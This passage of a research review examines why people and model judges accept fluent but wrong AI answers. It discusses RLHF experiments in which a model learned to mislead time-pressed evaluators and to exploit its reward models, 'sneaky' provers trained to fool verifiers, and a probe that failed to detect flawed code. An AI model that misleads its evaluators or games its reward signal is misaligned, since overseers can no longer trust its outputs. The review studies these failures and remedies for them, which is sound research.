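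Chandna and colleagues found the problems while trying to build on the experiment. When they repeated the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B 88.5% of the time.

The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model in training. In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages as lacking enough information to determine the right answer. These are one model's estimates, but GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for the task because it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages.

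The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, they couldn't check a quotation or a claim about the story. The model in training usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward models couldn't have reliably rewarded it for being right, so sounding plausible was nearly the only way to get a higher score.

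Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it. A reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

To test whether the faults mattered, Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened and missing passages.

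| Run | Passages | Model and prompts | Accuracy during training | Reward rises while accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Shortened or missing | Original | Fell slightly | Yes |
| All changes | Full | New | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |
| New model and prompts only | Shortened or missing | New | Stayed near chance | No |

An appendix to the critique gives the improvement with all changes as 36% to 70%, but the gain is large either way. Comparing the last two rows shows that most of the gain comes from access to the passage. Apparently, a model learns to find the right answer when it is able to and gets a higher score for it.

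The last row also conflicts with the critique's conclusion that the exploitation of the reward model was "entirely due to" the missing information. The pattern disappeared while the information was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. The prompts may have mattered, because they told both models that software would mark which quotations were genuine, which could discourage a model from inventing quotations. Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, and the team had a small budget.

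Their definition of the pattern also matters, because they count a run as exploiting the reward model only if reward rises and accuracy falls. In the original experiment, accuracy fell only from about 52% to 50%. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance is still earning more approval without being right more often, so the last run may differ less from the original than the table suggests.

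The faults in the programming task were milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. This could have led it to write dense, hard-to-read code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs, and they did not rerun the programming experiment.

### The reply

In a section of the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues reply that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They describe the design as a "model organism", an example of a problem that researchers create to study it. They never prompted or trained a model to deceive people, and nothing in the reward functions explicitly rewarded deception. They also call the resulting deception unintended because they think the reward models' flaws differ enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators.

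They say the missing passage simulates evaluators who don't have time to check a long text. Judges in earlier debate experiments had not read the whole story either. They defend the shortened passages by replying that common training software also truncates long inputs, and that leading laboratories can probably afford to train on long texts but many other companies may not.

The comparison with hurried evaluators is only partly convincing. People with three minutes and the full passage judged about 58% of the initial model's answers correctly, so they got at least some useful information from the passage, while the reward models could get none. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the debate experiments also had help that the reward models lacked, including software that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opposing adviser.

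The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which describes the experiment as a study of a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with research that uses rewards designed to be exploited. Truncation may be common, but a developer who noticed that it made nearly nine in ten training questions unanswerable would normally fix it. Wen and colleagues now say that intentionality is a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line, but they stand by their claim.

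The distinction matters for detecting such behaviour. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It almost perfectly spotted flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them (an AUC of 99.3%), but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

### Two claims to keep apart

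The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. For the reading questions, the evidence came from training in which neither the model nor the reward model had the information that competent developers would normally provide. Ordinary RLHF may still have this effect, and Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible. But they think the experiment provides little evidence about how often the effect occurs or how large it is.

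Even with these faults, the experiment shows that evaluators accepted these particular wrong answers. The evaluators had the full passage, and the reference labels came from people without a time limit. However the model came to write its arguments, people with three minutes to check them accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% before training. This shows that a small model can produce arguments that mislead careful people under time pressure, and that a training signal that does not depend on whether answers are correct is enough to produce such arguments.

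Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the rerun does not show whether a properly trained model's remaining errors would be just as convincing. They argue that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time, and its rising accuracy would then hide the fact that its errors had become more convincing.

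Higher accuracy would still reduce the number of wrong answers people accept. Suppose that in the setting with the general reward model, evaluators accept wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured. Of every 100 answers, about 22 would be wrong and accepted before training (48 wrong answers at 46.7%), and about 35 after the original training (50 at 70.2%). If the model from the rerun were 72% accurate and its errors were as convincing as those after the original training, about 20 would be wrong and accepted. People would then accept slightly fewer errors than before training, although each error would be much harder to catch. Deciding between these possibilities would require a new human study with the corrected training.

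### Later training studies

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, the evaluator gave more than 80% of responses a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements) all became more frequent. This is further evidence that training for approval can promote misleading language. But the ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't give a false acceptance rate.

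Two studies from 2026 used model judges that saw the whole question, so they avoided the main fault in the reading experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell with further training, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the true answers. A judge that has all the relevant information can therefore still be exploited if it isn't capable enough to use it.

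In the same study, the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, and they put no limit on the length of its critiques. During training, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards wordy text.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), small Qwen3 models judged their own answers to school mathematics problems and were trained using those verdicts. For the 4B model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, acceptance hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers more often after the first kind of training. These wrong answers were neatly structured and, on average, shorter than the wrong answers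 accepted earlier, so added length can't explain why judges accepted them.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning. When the models could reason step by step, they answered 76% to 88% of problems correctly to begin with, and the judge accepted only 9 to 13 points more answers than were correct. Simple arithmetic explains part of this difference:

share accepted − share correct = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

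The gap between approval and correctness can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, which is 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the shortened passages kept accuracy near 50%, so the gap could have been as large as 50 points. Chandna and colleagues reached 72% accuracy with full passages, which limited the gap to 28 points.

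## How expertise and time limits change susceptibility

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, general readers with three minutes per question accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. More time would probably have helped them, and more knowledge might have helped on technical subjects. But "expertise" and "time" each cover several factors that may have different effects.

Knowledge of the subject, skill at checking, and familiarity with how AI systems fail can each help an evaluator spot a wrong answer. Suppose an AI system gives the wrong dose of a medicine and cites an invented paper. A pharmacist may know the right dose. A librarian may not, but can look for the paper and find that it doesn't exist. An AI researcher who knows neither the dose nor the literature may still be suspicious, because language models sometimes invent references.

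Lack of time also takes several forms. A hard limit can stop an evaluator halfway through a check. An evaluator without a limit may stop early because nobody rewards them for finding errors. Someone who has judged 50 answers may be too tired to check the next one properly, however much time they have.

### Two hypotheses about experts

The *protection hypothesis* is that expertise makes evaluators less responsive to surface features in general, because they can judge the content directly. The *substitution hypothesis* is that expertise changes which features persuade them. Experts may ignore an assertive tone or extra length but trust an answer with correct terminology and the structure they expect, because in their experience people who write like that usually know the subject.

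Both hypotheses allow experts to discriminate better than lay readers, simply because they know more. They differ in when the acceptance threshold moves. In an invented example, lay readers have a d' of 0.5 and experts a d' of 1.5. Everyone starts with a c of 0, and any feature that persuades them lowers c by 0.5. If lay readers respond only to tone and length, the false acceptance rates are:

| Evaluators | Plain answers | Long and assertive | Correct terminology, familiar structure |
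|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Experts, protection | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Experts, substitution | 23% | 23% | 40% |

A study that used only plain answers, or only long and assertive ones, would find the experts more accurate under either hypothesis. To tell the hypotheses apart, it would also need wrong answers written the way experts write. If only the wrong answers had that style, the experts' d' would fall from 1.5 to 1.0 under the substitution hypothesis.

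Neuroscientists marked explanations down for irrelevant remarks about the brain, which fits the protection hypothesis. The idea that fluent terminology removes mathematicians' usual warning signs fits the substitution hypothesis. Neither is based on a comparison of how experts and lay readers judge the same wrong AI answers.

### Lay readers and physicians

The closest thing to such a test is a study of medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as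 *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

In one of the experiments, 96 lay people each read ten questions with an answer, without knowing who had written it:

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | How well they understood it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

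Treating the low-accuracy answers as wrong gives a d' of about 0.5 and a c of about −1.4, so these readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and accepted nearly everything. Length can't explain why they preferred the AI's answers to the doctors', because the three kinds of answer were about equally long. But they found the AI's answers easier to understand, and some of the doctors' replies were abrupt and full of typing errors.

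The 87% is only roughly a false acceptance rate, since an answer also counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians had said "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the two about equally accurate. Some of the low-accuracy labels may therefore reflect distrust of AI, or the AI's fluent style may have led the six to miss errors their colleagues had caught. An independent check of each answer's accuracy would be needed to decide between these explanations.

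The study is good evidence that lay readers accept medical answers that physicians doubt. It can't show that physicians are less susceptible to surface features, because it used their own verdicts as the reference labels, which made the physicians right by definition. The tasks also differed, since physicians assessed accuracy while the lay readers imagined themselves as patients and said whether an answer seemed valid.

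### Other evidence on experts

In 2023, many developers were training small models to imitate ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had 71 crowdworkers compare such a model's outputs with ChatGPT's, without telling them which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on a set of factual questions, imitation training had lowered the larger imitation model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mainly taught the model ChatGPT's style, and the share of outputs with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%.

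One imitation model's answer compared two reinforcement learning methods in a tidy list that was wrong throughout, and a reader without training in the field would be unlikely to notice. Gudibande and colleagues plausibly conclude that evaluations need domain experts, but no experts took part, so the study doesn't show that they would have done better. The factual questions were also separate from the requests the crowdworkers saw, so the study doesn't measure how often crowdworkers accepted false answers.

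Experts can miss many errors in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of it. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct output. If everything they didn't reject counts as accepted, their false acceptance rate was 56%, with a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7. They caught 40% of the errors where the judge wrongly missed something and 51% of those where it wrongly reported something. They may have doubted some of the errors they didn't reject, and without a lay group for comparison, we can't tell how much their expertise helped.

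Interviews make domain knowledge look more protective than this. Most ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when an answer was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One said they sometimes noticed an error because the answer was "a weird way to say it", a method that fails if the wrong answer is well written. But people can only recall the errors they noticed, so such interviews overstate how well users detect errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers assessed AI answers about scholarly papers. Five worried that plausible false statements would mislead non-experts, but the study did not test this.

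The evidence on familiarity with AI is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that a book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a reporter who covers AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up. Both writers presumably knew that language models invent quotations. Knowing about a type of error evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will check for it, but we can't tell from two cases how often such knowledge helps.

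### What else differs between experts and crowdworkers

Experts and crowdworkers usually differ in pay, motivation and access to tools as well as in knowledge, so a difference in their accuracy may not come from expertise alone. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) illustrates this problem, although its participants judged the meaning of "they" in sentences, not AI answers. Local students with a background in English language were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for crowdworkers without one. But crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English language scored only 68.5%. The paper's explanation is that the platform did not make clear that this expertise meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention. Either way, self-reported expertise is a poor measure of crowdworkers' actual expertise.

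### The same questions with and without a time limit

The effect of a hard time limit is easier to measure, because the same people can work with and without one. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced the reading questions, originally with four options each, that Wen and colleagues and several of the debate experiments later used. Workers from a single pool of 45 answered these questions without seeing an AI's answer. They were right 48.2% of the time when they had 45 seconds per question to search the passage and answer, and 91.2% of the time when they had no limit. If workers who didn't know the answer guessed at random, they had found it for about 31% of the questions with the limit and 88% without it.

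The time limit probably has a smaller effect on ordinary questions. The question writers earned a bonus whenever most timed readers got a question wrong, so they had a reason to write questions that a quick search wouldn't answer. The untimed readers also helped set the reference labels with their votes, which raises their score a little. This can't account for much of the gap, because the majority answer of new readers, whose votes didn't count towards the labels, was right 93.5% of the time on a sample of the questions.

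Without a time limit, workers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage with 20 questions, or about three minutes per question. The main benefit was that they could read the whole passage. A three-minute limit for a single question about an unread passage is therefore much tighter than it sounds.

Practice made up for some of the missing time. Accuracy under the 45-second limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think workers had found better ways to search. This suggests that skill at checking matters most when time is short. Some of the rise may have occurred because the researchers dropped several inaccurate workers along the way.

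### Chosen effort

When evaluators choose how long to spend, they are often no more accurate when they take longer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took two and a half times as long with Wikipedia passages as with explanations and were no more accurate overall. This is weak evidence against giving people more time, because they tend to spend longer on the hardest items. Suppose an evaluator spends one minute on each easy answer and gets 90% right, and spends three minutes on each hard one and gets 65% right. Extra time will look harmful, even if the evaluator would have got only 50% of the hard ones right in one minute.

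Time helps only if the evaluator can use it to find evidence. A reader who has the passage can look for the relevant paragraph, while a lay reader with a medical answer and no other source can only reread the answer. Rereading a fluent, wrong answer may just make it more familiar.

At work, how carefully people check AI output depends on what happens when they miss an error. Axios reports that checking can use up the hours the tool saved, and cites March 2026 research which found that service workers skipped the checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A domain expert in that position may be no harder to mislead than a lay reader, because knowledge can't help with an answer the expert only skims.

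### Dense tasks and fatigue

Evaluators of AI answers might lower their standards after many items, as quality-control inspectors do late in a shift. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025) appears to support this. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds, and the study reports that they relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. They rewarded long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes to it, and no evaluator objected.

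The design can't show that density or fatigue was responsible. The number of questions fell from ten to seven to six, the type of question changed every time, the rounds took place in different months, and the researchers simplified the last form. Evaluators paid more attention to references in the second round, but a preparation mistake had spoiled the citations in the first, so they could hardly have relied on them then. Oliveira and colleagues give no false acceptance rate for any round.

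The evaluators belonged to a team that studies generative AI and knew the purpose of the experiment, but they still missed errors. This is weak additional evidence that familiarity with AI isn't sufficient protection, since there were only three evaluators and no comparison group.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

No study cited here varies expertise, time and surface features together. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, but they could have doctors and lawyers judge both medical and legal answers. Each participant would then be an expert in one field and a lay reader in the other, with the same pay, motivation and access to search tools in both. Professionals are not typical lay readers, so a third group from the general public would also be useful.

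Each answer would be written in the three styles from the invented table: plain, long and assertive, and expert-like. Half of the answers would be wrong. Specialists outside the experiment would set the reference labels without a time limit and without knowing who wrote the answers. Each evaluator would judge half of the answers under a tight time limit and half without one. The usual precautions for a rewriting experiment would apply.

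With 220 evaluators judging 60 answers each, the study would collect about 550 verdicts on wrong answers for every combination of expertise, time and style. It would mainly test whether expert style raises false acceptance more inside an evaluator's own field than outside it. The standard error of that difference would be about 4 percentage points at either time limit, or somewhat more because each person judges many answers. The substitution hypothesis predicts a difference of 17 points in the invented example. The protection hypothesis predicts no difference, or a negative one if expert style also impresses lay readers.

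The same data would show whether a time limit makes surface features more persuasive, and whether experts benefit more than lay readers from removing it. If the answers came in random order, comparing each person's first 20 verdicts with their last 20 would measure fatigue. Paying a randomly chosen half of the evaluators a bonus for every error they catch would show how much their susceptibility depends on the effort they choose to make.

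## Trials of ways to reduce reliance on presentation

Remedies can change the answer, help the evaluator or correct the scores afterwards. If a trial of any remedy counts only the errors people catch, it is unclear whether the remedy made them more accurate or just more likely to reject answers. For example, a bonus for every error caught would probably lead evaluators to reject more wrong answers, but they could also earn it by rejecting more answers of every kind.

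### Better judgement or only more suspicion

In the earlier invented example, an evaluator sees 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, all polished, and accepts 54 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Suppose one remedy only raises the acceptance threshold, while another helps the evaluator to see errors:

| | Correct accepted (of 60) | Wrong accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
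| No remedy | 54 | 20 | 74% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| More suspicion | 40 | 8 | 72% | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Better discrimination | 54 | 8 | 86% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

Both remedies cut the false acceptance rate from 50% to 20%, so researchers could not distinguish them in a trial with only wrong answers. But the suspicious evaluator also rejects 14 more correct answers. Suspicion may still be worthwhile. It prevents 12 wrong acceptances, so it reduces total harm if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. As AI systems improve, suspicion prevents fewer wrong acceptances and rejects more correct answers. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, it would prevent 3 wrong acceptances and reject 21 more correct answers, so accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than 7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

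Some remedies seem to work mostly by making people more suspicious of advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test or estimate quantities in images. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow good advice.

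### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. They then tried *prover–verifier training*, which adds a much smaller model, the verifier, that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prompt gives the large model, the prover, one of two roles. It should write correct solutions when "helpful" and wrong ones when "sneaky", and in both roles it should get a high score from the verifier.

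Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles.

Both models then restart from their original state, and the verifier's training data now includes the latest sneaky solutions. To calculate the prover's reward, let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

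reward = s, if s is positive and the solution fits the role

reward = −s, if s is positive and the solution does not fit the role

reward = −1, if s is zero or negative

The goal is a helpful prover whose solutions are always correct and always accepted (*completeness*), and a verifier that rejects every wrong solution a similar prover could write (*soundness*). Real models only approximate this, but over successive rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

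To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half of the solutions were correct, and all came from problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round, and people needed less time. Because half of the solutions were correct, becoming more or less willing to accept solutions would have raised accuracy only if people had initially accepted too many or too few. People therefore seem to have become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. But by the end, they judged the solutions only about as well as those of the starting model. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to check. This training avoided that problem, and the model still solved many more problems than at the start.

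The sneaky prover may have learned to fool people as well. In a pilot study, ten contractors were less accurate at judging its solutions from later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

Surface features can also interfere with training. By the end of the first round, a tiny classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly. Most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were wrong, so the verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. In the last round, the classifier did little better than chance. Under another reward, which prioritised whether a solution was correct or wrong as its role required, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart and the verifier did not consistently become harder to fool.

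Training for checkability also reduced accuracy. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Because it made twice as many errors, people would end up with fewer wrong answers only if they accepted its errors at less than half the rate.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing its answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. That version had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may account for much of the gap. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but no people judged them, so they may only look easier to check.

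Both studies used school mathematics with known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also describes a different approach, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer while someone is using the model. This approach requires a rule for checking answers, which rarely exists for medical or legal questions.

### Giving every answer the same plain format

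A simpler idea is to rewrite all answers in one plain style before anyone judges them. This seems likely to help model judges more than human ones. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and similar formatting to plain prose with identical content. On 30 of the pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%.

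*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rewrite two responses in a shared style so that they differ only in the answer they give. This could be a starting point for reducing reliance on presentation, but nobody seems to have tested whether judges decide more accurately after such rewriting.

Removing polish would help evaluators if it were more common in wrong answers, but not if it were more common in correct ones. The model used to rewrite answers could also change whether they are correct. A one-sided answer would be just as misleading in plain prose.

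### Critiques written by a model

Critiques can help evaluators find flaws they would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long passages, with or without eight critiques by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their author had tried to hide. With critiques, people found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without, and took only slightly longer.

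Evaluators also became harsher when they saw critiques. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid with critiques and 73% without, so evaluators were not just accepting any complaint. But evaluators raised more objections overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. The experiment did not measure how often evaluators rejected a flawless summary.

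McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, CriticGPT, to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that raters could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program.

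But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or edit its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's own, but more than purely human reviews.

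An invented bug does the most harm when the code is correct, but the main tests used code with known bugs. These tests show that critiques reduce missed errors, but not how many correct programs reviewers would reject because of a critique. In another test, the researchers ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some raters may have believed an invented fault.

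Critiques also have surface features that can sway a judge. For example, the critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained seems to have persuaded its judge simply by writing long critiques.

### Research help for people without domain knowledge

Critiques help if the reader can tell which are right. *Confirmation bias* tested a way to help people who lacked the knowledge to do this. The participants, 106 freelancers in the UK, answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

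The guidance did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, and always agreeing with GPT-4 would have made them right 75% of the time. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but the guided group moved less when it was right. If anything, the guidance made people slightly worse at telling GPT-4's correct answers from its wrong ones.

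Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many found no contrary evidence and took that as confirmation, although they often hadn't looked in the right place. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its guiding questions would lead a non-expert towards the right one.

The study also reexamined an earlier success, in which people who could talk to a model beat both the model and people working alone. Some of them may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses on the others, and the model is right 75% of the time on any set of questions. The person alone gets 65% right, but the pair gets about 83%, even if the person never detects an error by examining the model's answer. A trial of a remedy should therefore compare it with plain deference to the model.

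### Judging before seeing the answer

Someone who forms their own view first has something to compare the AI's answer with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The table pools these last three designs, which did not differ significantly:

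| | Advice at once | Advice delayed | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Delaying the advice reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have made less use of the correct ones. The table implies that people given a correct suggestion were right about 72% of the time when it came immediately and 67% when it was delayed. These rates would put d' at about 0.2 with immediate advice and 0.5 with delayed advice, but the estimate is rough and the difference could be due to chance.

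Participants tended to give worse ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also harm task performance. The method requires an evaluator who can form a view. A lay reader who answers a question about surgery before seeing the AI's answer may have only a guess to compare with it.

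### Instructions, rubrics and panels for model judges

The simplest way to make a model judge rely less on style is to instruct it to ignore style, but the indirect evidence for this is not encouraging. *The Silent Judge* prompted judges to consider correctness and clarity, yet labels giving a source or date still swayed them. An instruction can also overcorrect and make the judge penalise polish. Data augmentation overcorrected for some features when researchers used it to retrain reward models.

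A rubric divides the verdict into separate items, and the judge has to check each one. Rubrics for mathematical proofs made strong graders more accurate, but weaker graders gave points to wrong proofs that merely mentioned the expected steps. An item such as "applies Hall's theorem" makes this mistake more likely than one such as "shows that the conditions of Hall's theorem hold".

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each independently have a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer. A majority then accepts it 22% of the time. If the answer is so well presented that each judge has a 70% chance of accepting it, a majority accepts it 78% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. Repeated verdicts from a single model help even less, as in proof grading.

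### Correcting the scores afterwards

Statistical adjustment can correct a total without correcting any of the verdicts behind it. If researchers know an evaluator's acceptance rates for correct answers (H) and wrong answers (F) from a labelled sample, they can estimate how many of a system's answers are correct:

share correct = (share accepted − F) / (H − F)

The evaluator of polished answers accepts 74 of 100, with an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.50. The formula gives (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.40, or 60%, which is the true share of correct answers. But it doesn't identify which 20 of the 74 accepted answers are wrong, so acting on one of them is no safer than before. H and F must also be measured on answers similar to those being judged. With the rates for plain answers, 0.80 and 0.30, the estimate would be 88%.

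Style adjustment on voting sites has the same limit, since it can change a model's rank but not what any voter believed. A developer can subtract a length penalty from each of a reward model's scores. This can change which of two answers wins, but it can't separate a correct answer from a wrong one of the same length.

### Which remedies improved discrimination

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they helped evaluators tell correct answers from wrong ones. The ranking is rough because the trials used different tasks and baselines.

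| Remedy | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, when the judge can't see the source text | Far fewer accepted | Somewhat fewer accepted | Better |
| Reference solutions, for strong proof graders | Less over-scoring on ordinary proofs | Scored more accurately | Better |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Less confidence | More confidence relative to wrong ones | Better, after selecting data |
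| Prover–verifier training | Only combined accuracy known | Only combined accuracy known | Better than after training for correctness alone |
| Model-written critiques | More flaws found | Not measured | Probably better |
| Paired arguments | Fewer accepted | Mixed results | Possibly better |
| Delayed advice | Fewer accepted | Probably somewhat fewer accepted | Possibly better |
| Disclaimers, highlighting, implicit answers | Less reliance | No general gain in appropriate reliance | No clear gain |
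| AI-written research guidance | No change | Less confidence | No gain, possibly worse |

Most of the remedies near the top of the ranking give evaluators information they lacked, such as an opponent's evidence or a correct solution. The disclaimers and delays lower down are mainly meant to make evaluators more careful with what they already have. Critiques could rank higher or lower once someone tests them on flawless answers.
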